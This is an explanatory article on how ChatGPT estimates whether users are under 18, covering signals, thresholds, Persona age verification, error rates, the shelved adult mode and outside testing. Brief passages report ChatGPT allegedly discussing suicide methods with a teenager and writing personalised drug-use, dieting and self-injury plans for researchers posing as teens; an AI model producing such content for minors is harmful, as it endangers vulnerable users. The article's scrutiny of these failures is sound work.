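# How ChatGPT Estimates Whether a User Is Under 18

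## Why OpenAI began estimating users' ages, and how the system was rolled out

ChatGPT has an ordinary version for adults and a restricted one for teenagers. To decide which version an account gets, OpenAI uses a model that estimates whether the owner is under 18, based on signals such as how the person uses the account and how long it has existed. If the model estimates that the owner is a minor, OpenAI automatically gives the account the teen version. An adult who is given the teen version by mistake can get the ordinary one by proving their age.

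OpenAI needs a way to tell minors from adults because it applies different rules to each and cannot see who is typing. The simplest way is to ask for a date of birth, but a 14-year-old can get the adult version by entering an earlier year, which is why IT Brief UK, a trade publication, describes the birth-date box as an honour-system check. Requiring everyone to show identification would mostly burden adults. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in April 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), the notes of a meeting between the company and European online-safety organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of minors using it each week at 100 million. On those figures, about eight adults would have to show identification for every minor.

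Age assurance covers the ways a service can establish how old someone is. A *stated age* is whatever the user enters at sign-up, and nobody checks it. *Age prediction* works from behaviour. In a hypothetical case, an account used from four in the afternoon until bedtime, mostly for algebra homework, may look like a teenager's whatever birth date its owner gave. *Age verification* requires proof, such as a passport or a live selfie, and OpenAI leaves it to an outside company, Persona. "Age prediction" is OpenAI's own term. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* treats it as a new label for what the industry already calls age inference, at a time when an international standard is meant to settle the vocabulary.

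Prediction is a compromise between the other two methods. Most people don't have to do anything extra, but it will get some people's ages wrong.

### The lawsuit and the plan of September 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts and gave him detailed instructions (O'Sullivan, *‘ChatGPT for teens’, OpenAI launches the chatbot for minors*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the family also alleges the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, and counts at least eight suits over users' deaths by March 2026. US regulators had also opened an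 inquiry into chatbots and children.

*OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*, a Techstrong.ai report, notes that OpenAI had already promised parental controls in August. On 16 September 2025, OpenAI published two posts that went further. Neither mentions the Raine case, so the link between the suit and the plan is an inference from timing and content. The inference is fairly safe because much of what the posts promise concerns teenagers in suicidal distress.

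OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes a plan to build a "long-term system" for telling whether a user is over or under 18, and to send anyone identified as a minor to a version of ChatGPT with its own policies. Those policies would include blocking graphic sexual content and, in rare cases of acute distress, potentially involving the police. Where OpenAI lacked confidence or information about someone's age, it would default to the under-18 version and give adults a way to prove their age. The company had therefore decided, before the model went into wide use, that it would rather wrongly restrict an adult than treat a child as an adult.

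Altman (2025) made the case for estimating users' ages in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He starts from principles that he admits are in conflict. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, and he thinks those conversations deserve similar legal protection. He also thinks adults should be free to use the product as they like within broad limits. ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks it to, and it should help an adult write a short story in which a character dies by suicide, though by default it should not give instructions for suicide. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT should not flirt with minors, even if they ask, or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in fiction. If a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if that fails and the danger is imminent, the authorities.

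Because the rules differ so much, OpenAI has to sort users by age before applying them. With a single rulebook, it would have to either refuse the adult novelist or help the 14-year-old who claims to be one. This argument assumes that the protections a teenager needs would be wrong for adults. That is plausible for flirtation but less clear for suicide, since a desperate 19-year-old is in much the same danger as a desperate 17-year-old. OpenAI has since moved some way towards that view. In May 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it introduced an optional feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide.

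Altman says OpenAI might ask for an ID in some cases or countries, which he calls a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff". He does not count the prediction itself as a compromise, though it requires OpenAI to analyse how everyone uses ChatGPT, including adults.

OpenAI had not yet finished the system, and it said that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It told families that parental controls would be the most reliable tool in the meantime. This was reasonable advice, because a parent who links a child's account already knows the child's age and no estimate is needed.

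### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI released the parental controls worldwide on 29 September 2025, starting on the web. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts. Once the invitation is accepted, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. Linking also turns on extra content filters, which only the parent can turn off. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them when its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious safety risk.

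The parental controls work only if a family sets them up. They do nothing for a teenager who declines the invitation or whose parents have never heard of them. Age prediction could cover these teenagers.

Over the following months OpenAI also published a Teen Safety Blueprint, which states its policy on young users, and added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The principles commit the company to putting teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being open with them about what they can expect. The age-prediction model first appears in the release notes on 20 January 2026, and the notes have no entry for any tests OpenAI may have run in individual countries in late 2025.

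OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the wide rollout of the model to ChatGPT's consumer plans. It named some of the signals the model uses and said that adults wrongly classified as under 18 could confirm their age with a selfie check through Persona. Until then, the automatic safeguards had covered teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up. The rollout allowed OpenAI to apply them based on an estimate, regardless of the birth date a user had entered. The safeguards restricted gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming.

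OpenAI soon also used the estimate to limit who saw advertisements. When it began testing them in the United States on 9 February, it excluded users who had said they were under 18 and users it predicted were under 18.

The European launch is harder to date. In January OpenAI promised it "in the coming weeks", citing regional requirements. Three months later the system was still not available in the EU, according to the notes from Better Internet for Kids, and in May OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) again said it was coming soon. OpenAI seems never to have announced a launch date, and its release notes up to the end of October 2026 contain no entry for the launch. But in late November, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gave special instructions for age verification in Italy and said that people there who verify their age are exempt from prediction,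 which suggests that the model was already running there. The system therefore probably launched in at least one member state between May and November 2026.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI named the teen version ChatGPT for Teens and expanded it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, is placed in it automatically. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the company expected to complete the global rollout within two weeks. For schoolwork, OpenAI added a mode that uses questions to guide a pupil through a problem, set hours when that mode is on by default, and reminders when someone seems to be using the chatbot to skip an assignment. The new material also says that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Lauren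 Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, added that it should not call itself a friend.

The launch made wrong estimates more consequential. An adult whom the system treats as under 18 now gets a product built around homework, and a user under 18 whom it treats as an adult misses out on more protections than before.

The value of those protections is disputed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the American advocacy group Common Sense Media published in October 2026, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role play, but some other protections failed and a few got worse. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating openly on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account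 received an alert. These findings do not show whether the model sorts accounts correctly, because they cover only what happens once an account is in the teen version. However, the missing alerts weaken OpenAI's advice of September 2025, since alerts were part of what it had recommended to families as their most reliable tool.

By late November, OpenAI was also warning on its help page that predictions can change. If a new estimate moves an account to the teen version, even after months in the adult one, its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

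### Adult mode

OpenAI had another reason for the system besides teen safety. In its January announcement, the company says that age prediction also lets it "treat adults like adults", which the press understood as a reference to adult content. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) presented the rollout as part of OpenAI's preparations to allow such content, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age checks a necessary first step towards it.

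That content was adult mode, an option for erotic conversation. Altman had announced it on X in October 2025, saying OpenAI was confident it could keep sexually explicit chats behind an age gate. The company first planned to release it in December 2025, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then delayed it again. On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

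Adult mode required the prediction model to be more accurate than the teen version did. A minor mistaken for an adult ordinarily gets the standard ChatGPT, which has its own limits, but with adult mode the same error could give a 15-year-old access to explicit sexual text. According to press accounts, OpenAI's internal tests had found that the model misclassified far too many minors as adults for that purpose. The Decoder reported the share as about 12 percent.

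Estimating age was one of several difficulties. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably. When they trained on data that contained such material, the output included illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The company's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature. Its members feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach" while the Raine case was pending against the company. Some employees doubted that the work fitted OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little revenue, an objection that The Next Web thinks may have been decisive.

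Nearly all of this comes from the Financial Times, which relied partly on unnamed sources, and its reporting does not show how much each reason mattered. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, saying it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The timing suggests that age prediction was not mainly a way to allow erotica. OpenAI published its plan a month before Altman announced adult mode, and five months after shelving that feature, it began using the same model to direct users to ChatGPT for Teens. But Altman had wanted to loosen the rules for adults from the start, and the first example in his September post was flirtatious talk.

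## How an account is sorted, and how an adult gets out

A hypothetical 34-year-old maths teacher opens a ChatGPT account in June and enters her real date of birth. Over the summer she asks ChatGPT about recipes and train times. In September she starts using it after school to write algebra exercises, and in October OpenAI emails her to say that her account has moved to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has publicly explained part of how this could happen and most of what she could do about it.

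### The signals

In January 2026 OpenAI named four things the model looks at: how long an account has existed, what times of day its owner is usually active, "usage patterns over time," and the owner's stated age. Its current help page also mentions the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI gives both lists as examples, so there may be other signals, and "usage patterns" could cover almost anything. OpenAI says that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, but it has not explained why it chose these signals or how much each one counts, so we can only infer why they might help.

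The age of an account puts a rough lower limit on the age of its owner. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and OpenAI intends it for people aged 13 and over. Someone who joined at 13 in the first weeks is about 17 in December 2026 and will be about 18 a year later. By then, an account from those first weeks will suggest an adult owner, unless a child under 13 opened it. A new account is much weaker evidence of age, because people of every age open them.

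The times of day when someone uses ChatGPT probably help the estimate because most teenagers are in school on weekdays. A pupil's activity might start in mid-afternoon on school days, spread across the day at weekends and change again in the holidays. But many adults have a separate account at work and use their own only in the evening, which would look much like a pupil's weekday pattern.

Topics may be the most informative signal, but they are easy to misread. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* contrasts two accounts. One is new and is used in the evening to discuss homework and video games, while the other is three years old and is used at ten in the morning to ask about tax. Most people would guess right about those two, but they might do worse with a private tutor, a father checking his daughter's chemistry or the teacher with her algebra exercises.

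Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version, so the model matters mainly for people who have claimed to be adults. A child who lies only needs to claim to be 18, so a stated age of 18 could deserve more suspicion than one of 34. OpenAI has not said whether its model treats these ages differently.

All of this takes time to build up. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's report pointed out that a new user gives a platform no data to analyse, and asked how many prompts it would need to reach a reliable conclusion. OpenAI has not publicly answered that question.

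### From signals to a category

A system of this kind is a classifier. Its developers start with accounts whose owners' ages they already know. During training, the classifier adjusts how much weight it gives each signal until its answers fit those examples as well as possible. It can then combine the signals from a new account into an estimated probability that the owner is under 18. Accounts with a probability above the threshold go to the teen version, and the rest stay in the adult one.

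The teacher's case shows how this could work, using invented numbers. Suppose ChatGPT has one user under 18 for every eight adults. Before counting any signals, the odds that an account belongs to a minor are 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. Each signal multiplies those odds by its frequency among minors divided by its frequency among adults. If an adult birth date is half as common on minors' accounts as on adults' accounts, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. If recipes and train times are equally common in both groups, the estimate for the teacher's account stays at about 6 percent all summer.

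In the autumn, her account begins to show school subjects and after-school use. If school subjects are six times as common on minors' accounts and after-school use is twice as common, together they multiply the odds that she is a minor by 12. The odds become 12 to 16, a probability of about 43 percent. This calculation treats the two signals as independent, although both arise because she spends her days in a school. A good classifier would learn that they overlap and give them less weight. It could still misclassify her as a minor, because schools contain many more pupils than teachers.

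Whether 43 percent is enough to move the teacher depends on the threshold, and setting the threshold requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If misplacing an adult does harm *a* and missing a minor does harm *m*, the threshold that minimizes total expected harm is *a* / (*a* + *m*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the teacher stays where she is, but if missing a minor is four times as bad, it falls to 20 percent and she moves.

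Altman said in September 2025 that users would get the teen version when there was doubt about their age, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) repeated the rule that December. This suggests that the teen version applies even at some estimated probabilities of being under 18 that are below 50 percent. In January, OpenAI loosened the wording slightly, promising only "a safer experience" in such cases of doubt.

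OpenAI evidently accepts some doubt when it applies the rule, since its help page describes accounts that spend time in the adult version before a new estimate moves them. If any doubt were enough, nearly every adult who has not verified their age, including the teacher in July, would be put in the teen version. The company has not said how much doubt it accepts, or whether a new account with an adult birth date starts in the teen version until the model has data to base an estimate on.

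In its posts and help pages on age prediction, OpenAI does not state what type of model it uses, where the threshold lies, which accounts the model was trained on or how often it is wrong. It also gives no schedule for new estimates. Outsiders know the general inputs and can see the resulting category, but they cannot reconstruct how the model gets from one to the other.

Because an estimate can override a stated birth date and can change later, the teacher's honesty in June doesn't protect her in October.

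An account leaves the teen version when a verified birth date shows that the owner has turned 18, or when ChatGPT "determines" that the owner is an adult. OpenAI lists these separately, which suggests that verification isn't always necessary, but it doesn't say whether a new estimate is enough. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that if the account is linked to a parent's, leaving the teen version ends the link, stops the safety alerts and gives the account holder full control of the settings. OpenAI notifies the parent, but if an estimate alone can trigger the change, a mistaken one could end the link even when the parent knows that the child is 15.

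### What the teen version changes

The teacher may first notice the difference in what ChatGPT declines to write. The teen version turns on a setting called Reduce sensitive content, which makes the chatbot more cautious about most of the material covered by the January safeguards, such as gore and sexual role play. Adults can turn the setting on or off, but OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that the account holder cannot turn it off in the teen version. OpenAI says the setting makes unsuitable answers less likely but does not guarantee that every answer will be appropriate.

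Other restrictions come from OpenAI's instructions to its models about users under 18, which call for extra care with suicide and self-harm, dangerous activities and drugs, eating disorders, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When one of these subjects comes up, the model should offer a safer alternative, encourage the teenager to find help offline and, if the danger is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) gives one reason for such rules: in 2025, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers got ChatGPT to write personalised plans for drug use, severe dieting and self-injury.

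The instructions also cover how the chatbot talks. CDO Magazine notes that they are much stricter than the rules for adults and forbid immersive romantic role play. Since August they have also forbidden terms of endearment and any suggestion that the model is conscious. OpenAI describes all this as intended behaviour, and a model may not always follow its instructions.

ChatGPT may also suggest study mode, which guides students through schoolwork with questions, when a user seems to be trying to skip an assignment. This could be a particular nuisance for the teacher. If she asks for full solutions to twenty equations so that she can mark homework, her request may look exactly like one from a pupil who wants to avoid doing it. She will also get reminders to take breaks and, before some image uploads, a warning to check for private information.

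She does avoid the advertisements that adults may see on the free plan and on Go, a paid subscription, because the teen version has none. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares the rules for adults and teenagers, shows that the teen version is less restrictive in some areas than its name might suggest. Eligible teenagers in the United States can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT, and the Health feature is on by default. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links.

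A real teenager may also have a linked parent, who can change some of these defaults. Most settings are permissive by default. Voice, image generation, Health and the built-in browser that ChatGPT can use to visit public websites are on, and memory is on in most regions. Linking the accounts also leaves the teenager's conversations available for training OpenAI's models unless the parent changes that setting. Quiet hours and study hours are off until someone sets them.

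The parent may also be able to turn off Reduce sensitive content. That removes only this filter, and the account otherwise remains a teen account. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses both the controls and the alerts.

The alerts cover serious signs of self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI also notifies the parent if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. An alert briefly describes the type of concern but never includes the conversation.

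### Proving that one is an adult

The teacher can see how OpenAI has classified her by opening Settings, then Account, then Age. This shows only whether the account counts as under 18 or as 18 and over, and she cannot correct her date of birth there. She can choose "Verify age", which takes her to Persona. If she ignores the prompt, her account stays active with the teen protections in place.

Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The selfie must be taken in real time with a phone or webcam. The ID can be a passport, a driving licence or a national identity card, among other documents, as long as it is valid and shows the user's full name, date of birth and photograph. The user may cover the document number before uploading the ID. Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. Someone who cannot take a selfie can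 use an ID instead.

If Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections. This can take up to an hour, after which the user may need to refresh ChatGPT. If the check fails, the protections may stay. OpenAI limits the number of unsuccessful attempts but does not specify the limit, and a user who reaches it has to contact support.

A selfie cannot show a date of birth. OpenAI says it receives either a birth date or "an age prediction" from the process, which suggests Persona estimates age from the face when it has no document. In that case, the teacher has replaced an estimate based on her behaviour with one based on her appearance. At 34, she will probably pass easily. A 19-year-old who looks young might not, and would be more likely to succeed with a passport.

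In January OpenAI promised that adults placed in the teen version by mistake would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. But OpenAI now says on its help page that the availability of verification varies by account, and that a fault sometimes causes its mobile apps to show the "Verify age" option to people who cannot use it. To find out whether they are eligible, users have to open the verification page in a web browser and see whether the Persona check starts.

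OpenAI promises that adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version, a promise that covers the teacher. It does not clearly cover an adult whose account has been in the teen version from the beginning, perhaps because of a mistyped birth year. OpenAI tells people in other situations to check their settings, and it does not explain what makes an account ineligible.

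The age check is stricter in Italy for legal reasons. Persona may ask users there for both a selfie and an ID, and the check can be compulsory. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that an account can be deactivated if its owner misses the deadline. The owner can recover it without signing in, through a separate check by Stripe, a payments company. The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the account's age category. An Italian teacher who was in the teen version and missed the deadline would have to prove her age to Stripe to get back in, and then to Persona to get the adult version.

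OpenAI says it never receives the ID or selfie, and that its contractor, Persona, deletes them within seven days of verification. The deletion promise doesn't cover the birth date or age estimate that Persona sends to OpenAI, which OpenAI says it stores and uses under its privacy policy.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, so the teacher can't be returned to the teen version because of another term of algebra exercises. Adults who have never had a problem can also verify their age to opt out of prediction, if that option is available for their account. Anyone else who objects to the analysis can write to OpenAI's privacy team.

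## How to judge whether the sorting works

The maths teacher in October is a misplaced adult, because the system treats her as under 18. A 15-year-old who entered a 1998 birth date and still has the adult version is a missed minor. The teacher gets an email and can do something about the mistake, but the 15-year-old gets no email and is probably happy with the adult version.

Judging the system requires two error rates, the share of minors it treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as minors. Neither rate means much alone, because OpenAI could reduce either one to zero by putting every account in the same version. If it put every account in the teen version, for example, it would miss no minors but would treat every adult as a minor.

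Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose that with a threshold of 50 percent, the model misses 12 percent of minors and classifies 2 percent of adults as minors. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent might cut the first rate to 6 percent and raise the second to 5 percent. The model would be no better at telling ages apart, so a fall in missed minors is not enough to show that the model has improved. A better model could lower both rates at once.

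### The 12 percent figure

The best-known error rate comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the plans for adult mode. The Journal found that the system was at one point classifying minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Keegan gives the same figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

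These accounts leave out most of the information needed to interpret the 12 percent figure. They give no date for "at one point", no threshold and no corresponding rate for adults. They also don't specify whether the figure covers all minors or only those who had claimed to be adults, which matters a great deal.

Other reports give a less precise figure. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives an error rate of over 10 percent without specifying the type of error. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* also gives an error rate above 10 percent for predicting users' ages. The Next Web (2026) interprets the figure to mean that the system could misclassify roughly one in ten users.

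This figure may be the Journal's number, rounded down and given without its definition. But if it is the share of all users whom the system misclassifies, it is a different and less useful measure. If one user in ten were a minor, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 10 percent of users, yet it would miss every minor.

Neither OpenAI nor the press seems to have published a newer rate than the 12 percent, which could be well out of date. OpenAI promised in January to keep improving the model's accuracy, and its help page now says that prediction "is not perfect". The current rate could be higher or lower, since OpenAI may have changed the threshold as well as the model.

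### What the rates would mean for a billion users

By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users. If, for illustration, there were exactly 1 billion, 100 million of them minors, and the system missed 12 percent of those minors, then 12 million minors would have the adult version and 88 million would have the teen version. There is no published rate for adults wrongly given the teen version, so we can only try several possible rates.

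| Share of adults misplaced (assumed) | Adults in the teen version | All accounts in the teen version | Share belonging to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 million | 97 million | about 91 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 million | 106 million | about 83 percent |
| 5 percent | 45 million | 133 million | about 66 percent |

In the last row, the system correctly classifies 95 percent of adults, yet a third of the accounts in the teen version belong to adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small share of them is a large number of people.

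The same arithmetic can help decide where to set the threshold. In the invented example above, lowering it would move 6 million more minors into the teen version along with 27 million more adults, or 4.5 adults for each minor. That is worth doing only if missing a minor is more than 4.5 times as bad as misplacing an adult. Misplacing an adult is less bad if the adult can easily leave the teen version, so reliable age verification would make a lower threshold easier to defend.

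The real numbers will differ, mainly because many teenagers give their true age and go into the teen version without any prediction. Suppose 80 million of the 100 million minors do so, leaving 20 million for the model to identify. If it misses 12 percent of those minors and misclassifies 2 percent of adults, it moves 17.6 million minors and 18 million adults into the teen version. Minors would still own about 84 percent of the accounts there, but about half of the accounts the model moved would belong to adults.

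The Journal's 12 percent could also refer to all minors, including those who were honest about their age. In that case, all 12 million missed minors would be among the 20 million who lied, and the model would be missing 60 percent of the minors it is meant to find.

The example also leaves out people who use ChatGPT without logging in and treats the round figure of 100 million minors as exact. In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the detection of teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age as one of the things outsiders did not know about.

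### The Common Sense Media test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested accounts with false ages as part of its October 2026 assessment. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts with a stated age of 19. The institute does not give the exact number of accounts. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and depending on their parents for lifts, and they also stated outright that they were 13.

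None of the accounts moved to the teen version, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age. Its replies still reflected what the testers had written. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The chatbot responds to the current conversation, while the age model uses signals from across the account. Any information passed between them was not enough to change the account's category. The institute worries that parents who see such replies will assume the teen protections are on.

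OpenAI disputes the test. Fried (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* that the company told Axios the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting the age a user states, and that it can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime, users get added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

The reply is a fair objection to the test, which stopped after one week, because some accounts might have been moved to the teen version on the tenth day. But the reply is also an admission that a 13-year-old with a false birth date can spend two weeks outside the teen version even when everything works as OpenAI intends. Fowler argues that seven days is already too long, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers faster or require stronger age checks before letting people in.

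The reply is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's original rule of defaulting to the teen version when in doubt, since an account in its first week is a very clear case of incomplete information. OpenAI described to Axios a third, intermediate set of protections, which fits the looser wording of January 2026.

The testers noticed no extra safeguards during the week, but the intermediate protections may have applied from the first day, in which case there would have been no change to notice. Running the same prompts on a verified adult's account would have helped to show whether they were in place.

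OpenAI has a reasonable case for not moving an account based on one sentence, since people write dialogue, make jokes and ask questions for their children. But the age of 19 on these accounts was also only something a user had typed, and a teenager has a motive to claim to be 19, while hardly anyone gains by pretending to be 13. If a user repeatedly says they are 13 and talks about middle school all week, that should count for a lot.

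The result is also hard to reconcile with the 12 percent figure. If the system had a 12 percent chance of missing each such account, independently of the others, the chance of missing even three out of three would be about 1 in 580. The accounts were not independent, since the same team ran them in similar ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 12 percent rate does not apply to accounts like these in their first week.

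The test's results may not apply to real teenagers. The testers were posing as teenagers, and although they chose topics that would make them look young, other signals may not have done so. They averaged more than 140 prompts a day across a handful of accounts, which few 13-year-olds would match. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. A real teenager whose account showed a year of school-day habits might be much easier to recognise.

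An unfinished rollout is a less likely explanation, because the institute's screenshot of an account that had not been moved dates from 11 September, more than a week after the end of the two-week rollout that Constantin described.

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. It sent OpenAI a draft for factual review before publishing. Its test is good evidence that the system can go a week without reacting to very plain signs that a user is young, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

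### Adults who say they are in the wrong version

There is less evidence about the opposite error, in which adults are treated as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported after the January rollout that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been put in the teen version, and that there had been complaints since OpenAI began testing the feature. It suggests new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects as possible causes, but these are guesses. The Reddit users it quotes mostly object to having to prove their age to correct the error, including one who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie.

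Complaints like these show that the system mistakes some adults for minors and that some people find the process for correcting the error intrusive, but they don't show how often the error happens. If the system misplaced only one adult in a thousand, that would still be 900,000 people out of 900 million, enough to produce many complaints. Some complainants may also wrongly take a refusal as a sign that they were misplaced, since ChatGPT refuses certain requests from adults too.

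Complaints also overrepresent one of the two errors, because adults mistaken for minors lose something and complain publicly, while minors mistaken for adults have good reason to keep quiet. A company that set its threshold by the number of complaints would keep raising it and miss more minors each time.

### How well a selfie separates 17 from 19

An adult wrongly classified as under 18 may be able to correct the error with a selfie, so the system's accuracy depends partly on how well software can estimate age from a face. Persona has its own technology for this, but OpenAI does not say on its help page how old a face has to look to pass.

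The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests software that estimates age from faces. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, the head of Yoti, an age-check company, cites a NIST result for his company's algorithm, an average error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 in police photographs. That is impressive for estimating age from a face, but the error is nearly as large as the two-year gap between 17 and 19.

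By a rough calculation, an average error of 1.71 years would place about a third of people who are exactly 17 at 18 or older, and about a third of people who are exactly 19 below 18. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. A provider can add a safety margin, such as passing only faces that look at least 21. On the same assumptions, about 3 percent of the 17-year-olds would then pass, but more than 80 percent of the 19-year-olds would fail.

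Much better figures exist, but for an easier task. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 0.017 in a test called Challenge 25, meaning that it judged 1.7% of under-age faces to be 25 or older. The test works like the policy of a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The gap of several years between the age limit and 25 keeps the rate low, and the rate does not measure how well the software tells a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

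Results for whole populations can also make the software look more accurate than it is for people close to 18. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested 283,515 images and found error rates below 6 percent in both directions at the age of 18. But most populations include many small children and pensioners, whom almost any software would classify correctly, and the paper warns that the rates would be higher for a narrower range of ages around the threshold. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that accuracy tends to be poorest for teenagers and young adults, and that in the worst case software might mistake a 17-year-old for someone over 20, or for a child of 13 or 14.

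Mistaking an adult for a minor and mistaking a minor for an adult have unequal consequences in ChatGPT. A 19-year-old who fails the selfie check may still be able to prove their age with a passport, but a 17-year-old who passes it gets the adult version and is exempt from further age prediction. One wrong selfie result could therefore cause a minor who had been correctly identified to be treated as an adult until they turn 18.

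### Whether the right version protects a teenager

Correct sorting is only useful if the teen version protects teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same 390 mental-health prompts on the accounts of supposed 13-year-olds before and after the August launch. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. In response to those prompts, the share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, and the share that referred the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68 to 58 percent. ChatGPT mentioned a trusted adult more often, in 94 percent of answers, up from 87.

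The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the launch may not be the cause. OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information for users under 18 over the period, but Fried's report includes no figures from it.

The missing parental alerts are also in dispute. OpenAI says that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. In weeks of separate testing, it did receive four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour of it.

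All of these comparisons are between teen accounts at different times, so they don't measure how much worse off minors are when they are mistakenly given the adult version. One would need to know that to decide how many adults mistakenly given the teen version would be acceptable.

### What an outside auditor would have to measure

An auditor would first need a sample of accounts whose owners' ages are known independently of the model. People who have already verified their age with Persona would make a poor sample, since many of them did so because the model had flagged them. The auditor would do better to recruit families and adults who agree to have their ages checked, and to include teenagers who signed up with a false birth date. The auditor should report the missed-minor rate for those teenagers separately, because an average over all minors can hide a high rate in that group.

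The auditor should calculate both error rates from the same accounts, at the same threshold and on the same date, then repeat the calculation at other thresholds to show the trade-off OpenAI made in choosing its own. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a results page for a single face-estimation algorithm, is a useful example. It breaks errors down by exact age, sex and region of birth, and counts the images the software could not process. An audit of ChatGPT could do the same for people aged 16, 17, 18 and 19, and also break errors down by account age and country.

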